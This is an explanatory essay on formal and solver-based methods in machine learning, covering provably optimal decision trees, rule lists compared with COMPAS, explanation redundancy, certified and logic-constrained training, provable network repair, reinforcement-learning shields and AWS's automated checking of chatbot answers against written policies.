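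The case against SHAP has a similar gap. The proofs show that its scores can rank an irrelevant feature above a decisive one, but not how often users draw the wrong conclusion from them. A trial could show loan officers a set of decisions with AXps, SHAP scores or no explanation, then ask them to predict the model's decisions on new applicants. An AXp determines the model's decision only for applicants who match it, so its value in the trial would depend heavily on how many of the new applicants match.

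## The case for learning simple models with solvers

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that decisions about people's health or freedom should be made with models that a person can read in full. She distrusts tools that explain a complicated model by fitting a simpler one to it. If the simpler model agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, its explanations are wrong in the other 10 per cent, and if it always agreed, nobody would need the original. That argument does not apply to AXps, which explain a single decision exactly but do not describe the whole model. But Rudin also wants people to see how all the variables work together, which a single AXp cannot show.

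Rudin argues that simple models need not be less accurate than complicated ones, at least for data with meaningful features such as age or income. She attributes the belief that they are less accurate, which is the usual reason given for using complicated models, partly to the algorithms that build simple models. These may use 200 conditions where five would do as well. When such a model performs badly, its developer cannot tell whether simple models are unsuited to the task or the algorithm missed a better one. A solver can settle this by finding the best model of a given size and proving that no better one of that size exists.

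### Why the usual algorithm misses the best tree

CART, the standard algorithm for decision trees since 1984, is greedy. It picks the test that best separates the classes, divides the records accordingly, and repeats this in each group without reconsidering earlier choices.

Suppose a machine fails whenever exactly one of its two valves, A and B, is open. There are eight records, two for each combination of valve positions. A warning light misses one failure and gives one false alarm. Testing either valve first looks useless, because half the records on each side of the split are failures. The greedy algorithm therefore tests the light first. With at most two tests per record (a depth of 2), the resulting tree still misclassifies two records. A tree that tests A and then B classifies all eight correctly.

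To find the best tree, a solver minimises

(number of errors) / (number of records) + λ × (number of leaves)

where a leaf is an endpoint that gives a prediction, and λ is the accuracy the user would give up to have one leaf fewer. At λ = 0.01, the valve tree has no errors and four leaves, so it scores 0.04. A tree that tests only the light scores 2/8 + 0.02 = 0.27. At λ = 0.15 the order reverses, with 0.60 for the valve tree and 0.55 for the light.

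Finding the best tree is NP-hard, and the number of candidates grows very fast with depth. With 100 yes/no features, there are a million ways to choose the three tests of a full tree of depth 2, and 10³⁰ ways to choose the 15 tests at depth 4.

### A tree as constraints

Dimitris Bertsimas and Jack Dunn published a MILP encoding of the task in 2017. The following version is simplified to yes/no features. The tree has test 1 at the top, tests 2 and 3 below it, and four leaves, numbered from left to right. A "no" leads left and a "yes" leads right. Every variable is 0 or 1:

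- b(f, v) = 1 if test v uses feature f.
- r(i, t) = 1 if record i ends in leaf t.
- p(t) = 1 if leaf t predicts a failure.
- e(i) = 1 if the tree misclassifies record i.

Each test uses one feature, so the b(f, v) for each v add up to 1. Each record ends in one leaf, so the r(i, t) for each i also add up to 1. Two constraints then connect the tests to the leaves. If leaf t lies to the right of test v,

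r(i, t) ≤ the sum of b(f, v) over the features f that are "yes" in record i

and if it lies to the left, the sum runs over the features that are "no".

For example, a tree might test A first on a record with A closed, B open and the light on. The sum for the right-hand side of test 1 is b(B, 1) + b(light, 1) = 0, so the record cannot end in leaf 3 or 4. If test 2 uses B, the same reasoning rules out leaf 1 because B is open, so the record must end in leaf 2.

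The last constraints count the errors. For a record of a failure, the constraint is e(i) ≥ r(i, t) − p(t), so e(i) must be 1 if the record's leaf predicts no failure. For the other records, it is e(i) ≥ r(i, t) + p(t) − 1. Bertsimas and Dunn also let the solver switch a test off, so that all records go the same way and the tree has one fewer leaf.

This encoding needs 53 variables for eight records. Most are the r(i, t) variables, one for each pair of record and leaf, so 100,000 records in a tree of depth 4 would need 1.6 million of them. Bertsimas and Dunn's solver often ran out of time before proving that a deeper tree was optimal. Rudin complained that commercial trees from this line of work were often no better than CART's.

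A SAT solver can handle the same decisions if they are written as clauses. If record i has A closed, the clause (not b(A, 1) or not r(i, 3)) rules out leaf 3 for that record when the first test uses A. In 2018 Nina Narodytska, Alexey Ignatiev and colleagues used SAT to find the smallest tree that classifies every training record correctly. The user fixes the size of the tree, asks the solver whether one exists, and tries smaller sizes until the solver proves that none does. For the valves, the smallest such tree has three tests. Real data contain noise that no small tree can fit, so later encodings use MaxSAT to minimise the errors instead.

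### Purpose-built search

The fastest current methods do without a general solver. They rely on the fact that a test divides the records into two groups whose subtrees have nothing to do with each other. If V(S, d) is the smallest number of errors that a tree of depth d can make on the records S, then

V(S, d) = the smaller of (errors of a single leaf on S) and min over f of [V(S where f is "no", d − 1) + V(S where f is "yes", d − 1)]

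Testing A and then B produces the same four groups as testing B and then A, so the program stores each group's result and reuses it.

Bounds cut the search further. Once the program has found the valve tree, which scores 0.04, it can discard every tree with five or more leaves, because the penalty alone is at least 0.05. If two records have identical features but different classes, any tree must misclassify at least one of them, and the program can count that error in advance.

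GOSDT uses such bounds to find trees with few leaves. MurTree adds a very fast routine for the lowest levels of the tree. STreeD extends the method to other goals, such as group fairness or errors with different costs, as long as it can still optimise the two subtrees separately.

CORELS, which Rudin helped to develop, does something similar for rule lists, where the first rule that fits a person decides the prediction. Later rules cannot undo an earlier rule's mistakes. If the first few rules already score worse than the best complete list, CORELS discards every list that begins with them. On data about defendants in Broward County, Florida, it found the best list in under a minute:

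1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin compares this list with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The two have similar error rates on the Broward data, although COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If each entry has an independent 1 per cent chance of a typing error, about 73 per cent of COMPAS forms will contain at least one.

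The list's faults are also easy to see. A reader can tell that it makes different predictions for a 19-year-old man and a 19-year-old woman who both have no record, whereas finding such a pair in a neural network takes a fairness verifier.

But COMPAS is a weak comparison, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin herself says that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. She also reports that standard machine learning methods predict reoffending about as well as simple ones, and that in her work on New York's power grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. Correcting the data, which readable models made easier, helped much more. This is good evidence for simple models on tables of well-chosen features, though much of it comes from her own projects.

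### What the best tree gains

van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, compared STreeD with CART on 109 datasets, each with two classes and between 250 and 100,000 records. Both methods received the same yes/no features, and the researchers tuned the size of both kinds of tree. On records held back from training, the optimal trees were more accurate by 1.3 percentage points at depth 3, 1.6 at depth 4 and 1.7 at depth 5.

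The gain disappears when the size of CART's trees is not limited. CART's average accuracy was marginally higher than that of optimal trees of depth 5, but its trees were five times larger. On electricity price data with 10,000 training records, the two methods were about equally accurate, but CART used over a hundred leaves and STreeD used eight. The benefit of a proven optimum is therefore mainly a smaller tree, which matters only if someone will read it.

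More data did not close the accuracy gap between CART and STreeD at a fixed depth. On artificial data generated from trees of depth 3, CART with the same depth limit levelled off at 98 per cent accuracy, while STreeD reached 100. Trees can only approximate a straight line in steps, and when such a line separated the classes in the artificial data, CART without a depth limit was more accurate.

A solver finds the tree that is optimal for the training data, which can mean the tree that best fits the noise. Untuned optimal trees did worse on small samples than greedy trees of the same depth, but tuned ones were less sensitive to noise than CART trees.

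The study supports Rudin's complaint about greedy algorithms. It does not test her larger claim, because it compares trees only with other trees, not with neural networks or forests.

### How far the proofs reach

CART takes little longer than sorting the data. The time needed to find an optimal tree grows exponentially with the tree's size and the number of features, but only in proportion to the number of records. On artificial data, van der Linden and colleagues found optimal trees of depth 4 within minutes for 100,000 records with 250 yes/no features, and for a million records with 150 such features.

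Real data can have more features than that, because each possible threshold for income or age becomes a separate yes/no question. Tu and Fan (2026), in *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, used five datasets with 10,459 to 786,363 records and 230 to 758 yes/no features, and limited each run to ten minutes. Their method, Adaptive STreeD, uses a random forest to choose 20 promising features, finds the best tree for those, and then tries replacing the features the tree did not use.

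| Depth | STreeD, all features (median) | Adaptive STreeD (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 s | 5 s |
| 3 | 98 s | 13 s |
| 4 | 607 s, few proofs | 18 s |
| 5 | no tree | 42 s |
| 6 | no tree | 95 s |
| 7 | no tree | 224 s |

Part of the speed comes from merging records that agree on the chosen features and the class, which loses nothing. But because the search uses only the chosen features, it no longer proves that the tree is the best possible with all the features. The loss in accuracy seems small, since training accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of STreeD's in 60 of 75 comparisons at depths 2 to 4.

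Accuracy on new records peaked at depth 3, 4 or 5, depending on the dataset, so the depths that solvers cannot reach may offer little benefit.

Avoiding fixed thresholds is harder. Quant-BnB, which searches numerical features directly, struggles beyond depth 3, according to *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026). In *Recursive Pricing and Incumbent Subtree Column Generation for Solving Optimal Classification Trees*, Hu, Chen and Allen (2026) sometimes prove optimality faster than a MILP solver that starts from CART's tree, but they first reduce the list of thresholds, which they show can exclude the true optimum. A "provably optimal" tree may therefore be optimal only for the features, thresholds and depth that the proof covers.

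### Choosing among trees that are nearly as good

Many trees may score almost as well as the best one. Researchers call the set of all such near-best models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The TreeFARMS algorithm, from *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022), lists every tree in the set. Running GOSDT repeatedly on random samples of the data is a poor substitute, because it mostly finds the same tree again or trees that score too badly on the full data to belong in the set.

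Suppose a lender's best tree misclassifies 100 of 1,000 past loans and uses the applicant's age. The lender will accept up to 110 errors. It can list all the trees up to a chosen size that meet this limit, then remove those that use age and those in which a higher income can turn an approval into a refusal. Because the list is complete, an empty result proves that no tree within the size and error limits satisfies both rules, so the lender must drop a rule, accept more errors or allow a larger tree.

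A lender that knows the rule in advance can often add it to the search. For example, STreeD can optimise accuracy while limiting the difference between two groups' approval rates. Van der Linden and colleagues cite an attempt to achieve this with greedy trees by changing how the algorithm picks its tests, which brought no significant improvement.

A complete list also lets the lender pick the tree that turns away the customers it likes least, so an auditor would need to know how the lender chose the tree.

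### Tests that do not matter

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue that decision trees are not self-explanatory. A tree's prediction is usually explained by the path from the top to a leaf, but in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), they and Yacine Izza show that this path can contain tests that don't affect the decision.

Suppose a bank refuses anyone with an unpaid debt, a past bankruptcy or a fraud warning, and its decision tree checks for these in that order. An applicant with only a fraud warning follows the path "no unpaid debt, no bankruptcy, fraud warning". The fraud warning alone guarantees the refusal, so the AXp has one feature while the path has three. With 20 grounds for refusal, the longest path to a refusal would have 20 tests, but its AXp would still have one feature. Reordering the tests doesn't help, because one of them always comes last, and no smaller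 tree makes the same decisions.

Decision trees learned in practice also contain unnecessary tests. In one optimal tree for classifying tic-tac-toe positions, a path tests five squares, but two of them are enough to determine the prediction. In the published optimal trees that Izza and colleagues examined, 55 to 75 per cent of the paths contained unnecessary tests. They also used a commercial tool, Interpretable AI, to train trees of depth 6 or less on 30 datasets. Depending on the dataset, 0 to 86 per cent of the paths had unnecessary features, and on those paths an average of 17 to 45 per cent of the features were unnecessary.

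Larger trees can have a higher share of redundant paths. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) reports that, on data about reoffending, 28 per cent of the paths were redundant in a tree with 53 paths, compared with 53 per cent in a greedy tree with 306 paths.

Izza and colleagues worry that a doctor who reads an unnecessary test may focus on the wrong symptom. Marques-Silva has since called the proposal to replace complex models with interpretable ones "largely discredited".

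That claim goes further than the evidence. A path with unnecessary tests is still a correct guarantee, just longer than it needs to be. The extra tests are also quick to remove. Izza and colleagues' program took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree, after training that averaged 70 seconds. For neural networks, by contrast, an explanation with a weaker guarantee can take hours. Izza and colleagues also equate interpretability with short explanations of single decisions, while Rudin cares about reading the whole model. It is therefore sensible to learn a small tree and show people its AXps alongside it.

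### Images and text

Rudin limits her claim about accuracy mainly to data with meaningful features. A single pixel means little, and a tree of depth 4 tests at most four of the 784 pixels in any one handwritten digit. A tree of the same depth that checks a document for particular words has the same problem, since it tests for at most four words and ignores their order.

Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision, and that interpretability is harder to define there. She proposes building some interpretability into the network, for example by having it compare a picture with earlier cases to classify it. Such a network may be easier to follow, but developers still train it by gradient descent, with no proof that a better one doesn't exist.

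## The case for building rules into training

Gradient descent improves a network's average accuracy on its training examples, but the network can still break a rule that must hold for every input. For instance, all 22 networks for which Fairify reached an answer were unfair. Thomas Flinkow, Ekaterina Komendantskaya, Martin Vechev and others argue that the rule should influence training, since a verifier used afterwards can only report the failure. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) say in *Vehicle* that networks often have difficulty learning a required property from data alone, and offer a language in which one specification serves both training and proof.

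Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and only some of them guarantee that the finished network obeys the rule.

| Method | How the rule enters | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiable logic | A penalty for breaking the rule | None |
| Certified training | A penalty on worst-case bounds | None from the training, but proofs become much easier |
| Solver layer | A solver computes part of the output | The output fits the facts and rules given to the solver |
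| Constrained output layer | A last step moves each output into the allowed set | The rule holds for every input |
| Provable repair | A solver changes the trained weights | The rule holds for the stated inputs |

### From a formula to a loss

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures the network's mistakes. The gradient shows how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss. A differentiable logic turns a rule into a second loss, so training can also reduce violations of the rule.

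The best-known translation comes from Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*:

- a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0).
- "A and B" becomes the loss of A plus the loss of B.
- "A or B" becomes the loss of A times the loss of B.

A sum of such losses is zero only if both are zero, and a product is zero if either is, so the total is zero exactly when the rule holds.

One of their rules, for a classifier that sorts photographs into 100 classes, requires the probability p that a picture shows a person to be either very high or very low. Here p is the sum of the probabilities for "baby", "boy", "woman" and so on. Suppose the rule is "p ≥ 0.9 or p ≤ 0.1". At p = 0.6, the first part has a loss of 0.3 and the second a loss of 0.5, so the rule's loss is their product, 0.15. Raising p to 0.7 lowers the loss to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Training therefore pushes p up when it is above 0.5 and down when it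 is below. At exactly 0.5 the loss peaks at 0.16 and its gradient is zero, so the rule doesn't push p either way.

Fuzzy logics are older systems in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. In Gödel logic, the value of "A and B" is the smaller of the values of A and B. In Łukasiewicz logic, it is max(0, A + B − 1). Training then adjusts the model to raise the rule's truth value.

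In Łukasiewicz logic, the gradient can vanish even when a rule is far from true. If A and B are both 0.2, the value of "A and B" is 0 and stays 0 when either one rises slightly, so training cannot improve it. Fischer and colleagues use a similar example to criticize an earlier system. In DL2, the rule "A = 1 and B = 1" has a loss of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 at the same point, and raising either value reduces it. Gödel logic has a milder problem, because only the less true statement receives a gradient. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* that no differentiable logic has all the mathematical properties researchers want.

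The rule should also hold away from the training examples. Each training step therefore begins with a search for an allowed input that breaks the rule badly. The usual search, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases the violation, and brings it back whenever it leaves the allowed region. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

λ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − λ) × (rule's loss at the input found)

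Training uses only the data when the weight λ is 1 and only the rule when it is 0. A network trained only on a robustness rule could satisfy it perfectly by giving the same answer to every picture. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) found in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* that λ is difficult to tune and strongly affects how well each logic works. The 2025 framework adjusts the balance automatically during training.

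### What the penalties achieve

Flinkow and colleagues tested the 2025 framework on handwritten digits from MNIST. Their rule was that changing every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, must not change any output by more than 0.05. They measured how often the rule held for randomly altered images and for images altered by an attack that searches for violations.

| Training | Accuracy | Rule held, random changes | Rule held, attacks |
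|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 99.3% | 85.6% | 0.5% |
| With DL2 | 97.0% | 98.1% | 92.4% |
| With fuzzy logic | 86.3% | 99.2% | 92.2% |

The attack made the ordinary network break the rule on almost every picture, though random testing would have made the network look fairly safe. DL2 corrected most of this but lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. Fuzzy logic gave a similar result but lowered accuracy by 13 points.

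The other test used a small network that steers a gliding drone along a straight path by shifting its centre of mass. The table shows how often each rule held under attack, and how many times larger the steering error was than with training on data alone.

| Rule | Data only | DL2 | Fuzzy logics | Error, DL2 | Error, fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the path: pitch down | 34% | 98% | 98% | 1.8× | 1.9× |
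| Near the path at a suitable angle: moderate output | 0% | 95% | 83–86% | 2.9× | 3.0–3.1× |
| Just above the path, fast and pitching down quickly: pitch up | 0% | 95% | 92% | 3.4× | 3.2× |
| Near the path: similar inputs give similar outputs | 0% | 72% | 94% | 5.1× | 6.0× |

Neither kind of logic was always better. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so they probably come from only 64 test points, in which case a gap of three percentage points is a difference of two test points. The increase in error is easier to judge. For the last rule, DL2 raised the typical error from 3 to 15 per cent of the controller's whole output range, which could affect the drone more than the rule does.

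A rule that holds under 98 per cent of attacks still fails under the other 2 per cent, and a stronger attack might find more failures. Flinkow and colleagues say that loss functions that encode such rules provide almost no formal guarantees. The developer still needs a verifier, but training with the rule gives that verifier a reasonable chance of returning a proof.

### Training on guaranteed bounds

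Certified training aims to make that proof easier, mostly for local robustness. It differs from the methods above in how it estimates the worst-case loss. Those methods use an attack, which may miss the worst input and so give an estimate that is too low. Certified training uses bound propagation, which gives a loss at least as high as the true worst case, though possibly much higher.

MTL-IBP, one of the leading methods, mixes the two:

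α × (loss on guaranteed bounds) + (1 − α) × (loss at the attacked input)

Suppose the correct class in a two-class classifier still leads by 1 on the worst input an attack finds, but the bounds guarantee only that it trails by no more than 0.5. With the usual classification loss, ln(1 + e^−lead), the loss is 0.31 for the attack and 0.97 for the bounds. At α = 0.1, the mixture is 0.38. To lower it, training must both make the network more resistant to the attack and bring the bounds closer to the network's real behaviour.

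Crude bounds that treat each neuron separately are loose when neurons cancel each other out. Training on these bounds discourages such cancellation, which makes the network easier to verify but also restricts what it can compute. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, explains that the loosest bounds have worked best in training, ahead of tighter ones, because the loss they produce changes more smoothly as the weights change.

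He also measured how certified training affects accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs. A network trained only against attacks classified 88.2 per cent of the unaltered pictures correctly. When each pixel could change by 2/255 of the brightness range, it withstood a strong set of attacks on 73.3 per cent of them, but a verifier could prove robustness for only 1.2 per cent of a sample of 500. A certified network of the same design classified 81.6 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, withstood the attacks on 70.7 per cent and was proved robust on 64.4 per cent. Certified training therefore lowered ordinary accuracy by 6.7 points and slightly reduced resistance to known attacks, but it made proofs possible for most pictures. When pixels could change by 8/255, ordinary accuracy fell much further, from 78.2 to 55.1 per cent.

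The certified network in this comparison had already learned partly from the attack-trained one, because its training loss included an extra penalty for differing from that network in the last layer before the output. On average, this penalty raised ordinary accuracy by 1.8 points and certified accuracy by 0.9 at 2/255. At 8/255, it raised ordinary accuracy by about one point, with no clear gain in certified accuracy.

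The 2026 verification competition included problems from six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues report α,β-CROWN's results on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet is a harder set of photographs with 200 classes.

| Data and allowed change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
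| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

In the first two rows, the wider network looks less robust, but the time limit may be the only reason. If every picture that timed out were in fact robust, the wide network would reach 74.6 per cent and the standard one 72.6. Even after training designed to make proofs easy, which network seems better can depend on the verifier.

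Published figures in this field also tend to be too high. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report that researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. When they used separate images for this, every method did worse. They also found that many earlier comparisons had tuned the older methods badly. With careful tuning, the original method of training on crude bounds is still among the best for pixel changes of up to 8/255 when ordinary accuracy has priority, so newer methods have brought little progress there. For smaller changes, the newer methods are clearly better.

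These robustness results are for small images, and each image still needs its own proof. The verifier fails to find a proof for about a third of the CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 2/255.

### A solver inside the network

Ganesh and colleagues see more promise in solver layers, which give a network corrective feedback during training. But a SAT solver outputs only true or false, so a tiny change in its input usually leaves the output unchanged. The gradient is then zero, and the layers before the solver learn nothing.

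SATNet, a layer introduced by Po-Wei Wang, Priya Donti and colleagues in 2019, replaces each true/false variable with a vector that can turn smoothly. It solves a relaxed version of MaxSAT in which the clause weights are learned from examples. It computes the gradient from the equations that the solution must satisfy, without retracing the solver's steps. For example, suppose a layer's output y solves y³ + y = w. At w = 2, y = 1, and differentiating the equation gives a slope of 1/(3y² + 1) = 1/4. Raising w by 0.04 therefore raises y by about 0.01, however the solver found y.

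SATNet learned to solve 98.3 per cent of new Sudoku puzzles from examples, without being given the rules. It also appeared to solve 63.2 per cent of puzzles that showed the digits as handwritten pictures. In 2020, Oscar Chang, Lampros Flokas and Hod Lipson found that the training for these picture puzzles had included labels linking the pictures to their digits. Without those labels, SATNet solved none of them. In 2021, Sever Topan, David Rolnick and Xujie Si largely overcame this problem by first grouping similar pictures without labels. SATNet can therefore learn rules once it has reliable symbols, but it does not easily learn the symbols and the rules together. The rules it learns may also be wrong, and its answers come with no guarantees.

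Matt Fredrikson, Ganesh, Jha and colleagues published an SMT layer in 2023 that uses rules written by the user. The earlier layers turn a picture or other input into true/false facts, and the solver derives an output that fits them. Suppose the rule is "sound the alarm if there is smoke or heat", and the network detects smoke but no heat when the right answer is no alarm. The solver receives the facts, the rule and the right answer, which contradict one another. Only the fact "smoke" is involved in the contradiction, so the training signal goes to the part of the network that detected smoke. The solver finds that fact by searching for a minimal unsatisfiable subset, the same search that produces AXps, and it does not need to be differentiable.

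Here the output does follow from the user's rule, but the guarantee covers only the reasoning from the facts the network supplies. If the network mistakes steam for smoke, the solver will apply the rule correctly and still raise a false alarm.

### Outputs that cannot break the rule

A constrained output layer corrects the network's outputs so that they satisfy a rule. Suppose two outputs are shares of a budget and can add up to at most 1. If the network produces 0.8 and 0.6, the layer replaces them with the nearest allowed pair, 0.6 and 0.4. For the rule "every boy is a person", the layer can raise the score for "person" to at least the score for "boy". Gradients pass through these corrections, so the network learns to account for them during training.

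Flinkow and colleagues mention several such designs. CCN+ builds logical constraints into the output layer, and the Semantic Probabilistic Layer calculates exact probabilities over the allowed combinations. The Disjunctive Refinement Layer can handle an allowed set with gaps, such as "below 30 or above 50", where the nearest allowed value can jump from one side of the gap to the other. The Probabilistic Algebraic Layer covers rules with non-linear arithmetic.

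The guarantee needs no verifier and does not depend on the size of the network, a large advantage over methods that must analyse the weights. It suits rules that a program can check on one output, but not local robustness, which compares outputs at infinitely many inputs and so cannot be established by correcting them one at a time. An output can also obey the rule and still be wrong. A network that mistakes a bicycle for a boy will now, to be consistent, report a person as well. Fischer and colleagues cite experiments from 2017 in which strict constraints did no better in practice than penalties. This favours penalties when the aim is accuracy, but not when a single violation is unacceptable.

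### Repairing a trained network

Provable repair starts from a finished network that breaks its specification and looks for the smallest change to the weights that corrects it. The one-neuron network y = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) from the beginning broke the limit y ≤ 0.98 at x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0. If only the weight on x₁ may change, by an amount d, the solver minimises the size of d under the constraint

0.5 × (2 + d) ≤ 0.98

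The answer is d = −0.04, which gives y = max(0, 1.96x₁ − x₂). Since y is largest at that corner of the allowed region, the repaired network meets the limit everywhere in the region. Outside the region, the output at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 falls from 2 to 1.96, although it needed no repair.

In a deeper network, changing a weight can switch later ReLUs on or off, so the output is no longer a linear function of the weights. A MILP solver can represent each switch with a binary variable, but this usually makes solving slower. Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur avoided this in 2021 by keeping the original weights in a second copy of the network, which alone determines which ReLUs are on. The output then depends linearly on the weights of any one layer, so an LP solver can find the smallest repair of that layer or show that none exists.

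This method corrected misclassified photographs in SqueezeNet, an image classifier with roughly a million parameters. To repair a region containing infinitely many inputs, it has to divide the region into pieces on which the network is linear and constrain the network's output at the corners of each piece. The number of pieces grows quickly, so these repairs covered only lines between pictures of digits and two-dimensional slices of the inputs to an ACAS Xu network.

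The size of the weight change is a poor guide to how much it harms the network's performance on other inputs, and SqueezeNet lost some accuracy on other photographs after the correction. A developer can protect particular inputs by adding them as constraints. With too many constraints, the linear program may have no solution, and the developer must then try another layer or retrain the network.

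## The case for checking outputs instead of models

Roderick Bloem, Ufuk Topcu, Byron Cook, Aarti Gupta and others would check each of a network's answers or actions against explicit rules instead of repairing or verifying the network itself. Like a constrained output layer, this avoids analysing the weights, however many there are. A company can even check the answers of a language model that it rents and cannot inspect. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* that a learning system may be very complex inside even when the safety rules it must obey are simple to enforce.

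### How a shield looks ahead

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and some of those trials can do damage. A shield is a second program that blocks unsafe actions during and after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the construction with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in its new position for at least three seconds after every switch.

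1. The developer writes the rule in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to true/false logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". G(level < 100) forbids an overflow, and G((open and X closed) → (XX closed and XXX closed)) keeps a valve that has just closed shut for two more seconds.
2. A program translates the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that reads one step at a time and enters a failure state when a step breaks the rule.
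3. The developer supplies a rough model of the environment, here the water levels that can follow each level with the valve open or closed.
4. The program combines the two into a game with 602 states, in which the environment chooses the flows and the agent chooses the valve position.
5. The program marks the failure states as lost. It then marks every state where no action is certain to avoid a lost state, and repeats this until it finds no more.
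6. The shield allows an action only if it leads to a state that is not lost, whatever the environment does.

The resulting shield does not let the agent open the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could fill the tank to 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow could drain 3 litres. A check that looked only one second ahead would allow the agent to open the valve at 95 litres, and by the next second it would be too late to rule out an overflow.

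Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in small simulations. In one, a neural network had to learn to drive a car around a block without hitting the walls. Without a shield, its rewards rose during training, but it was still crashing at the end. With a shield, which took two seconds to compute, it never crashed and learned faster. In the video game Seaquest, a shield enforced the rule that a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent never broke this rule and scored about as well as it did without the shield.

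These guarantees hold only if the model of the environment is right. If the inflow could reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could flood the tank. The shield also needs accurate measurements. In Seaquest it read the oxygen level directly from the simulator, while the agent received only the screen image. A real car would have to estimate its distance from a wall, perhaps with an image network that nobody has verified. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) presents a shield that learns its model during training, so none is needed in advance. An incomplete model can omit dangers, however, so this method reduces violations but does not rule them out.

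### From a written policy to a verdict

A chatbot can produce any sentence, whereas a valve has only two positions, and a solver can check a sentence only after it is translated into logic. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this in a product called Automated Reasoning checks.

First, a language model reads a policy document in sections and turns it into variables and rules for an SMT solver. Each variable has a description in English, and a person can review and correct the result. This happens once per policy. Then, for every answer the chatbot gives, language models extract the facts it assumes (the premises, P) and what it concludes from them (the claim, C). If M stands for the policy's rules, the solver proceeds as follows:

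- If M and P contradict each other, the verdict is "impossible". This test comes first because contradictory premises would make every claim provable.
- If M, P and C have no joint solution, the claim must be false, and the verdict is "invalid".
- If M, P and "not C" have no joint solution, the claim must be true, and the verdict is "valid".
- Otherwise the claim could be true or false, and the verdict is "satisfiable", meaning undetermined.

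Suppose a company grants parental leave to employees with at least twelve months of service. The policy can be written as the rule eligible = (months ≥ 12). A chatbot tells someone, "You have worked here for 18 months, so you qualify." The premise is months = 18 and the claim is "eligible". The rule cannot hold if months = 18 and the employee is not eligible, so the answer is valid. If the chatbot tells someone with three months of service that they qualify, the answer is invalid.

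Now suppose employees must also submit a form, so the rule is eligible = (months ≥ 12 and form). The chatbot's answer "You have worked here for two years, so you qualify" is then undetermined. The solver returns one scenario in which the employee has submitted the form and one in which they have not, and the chatbot can use these to add the missing condition to its answer.

A small change in the translation can change the verdict. "Employees with twelve months of service get leave" could also be translated as the one-way rule "if months ≥ 12, then eligible". That rule doesn't determine whether people with less service are eligible, so the false promise to the employee with three months would be undetermined instead of invalid.

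The solver is most useful when several rules interact. In An and colleagues' example, a pensioner with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot answers that this is not enough. The price with the usual 40 per cent discount is $35.75. An and colleagues had two language models check the answer, and both accepted it. But visitors who accept a smaller discount can buy credits at 60 cents on the dollar, which brings the total down to $35.34. The solver found this combination and returned it as a counterexample.

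### What 99 per cent measures

AWS made Automated Reasoning checks generally available in August 2025. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow a company's rules, and it has advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy". The figure is below 100 per cent because language models do the translation and can make mistakes.

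To catch these mistakes, three language models translate each answer separately, and an SMT solver checks whether their translations agree in meaning. A claim's confidence score is the share of translations that imply it. By default, all three translations must agree, or the verdict is "translation ambiguous". Agreement does not prove that a translation is right, since all three models could misread a sentence in the same way.

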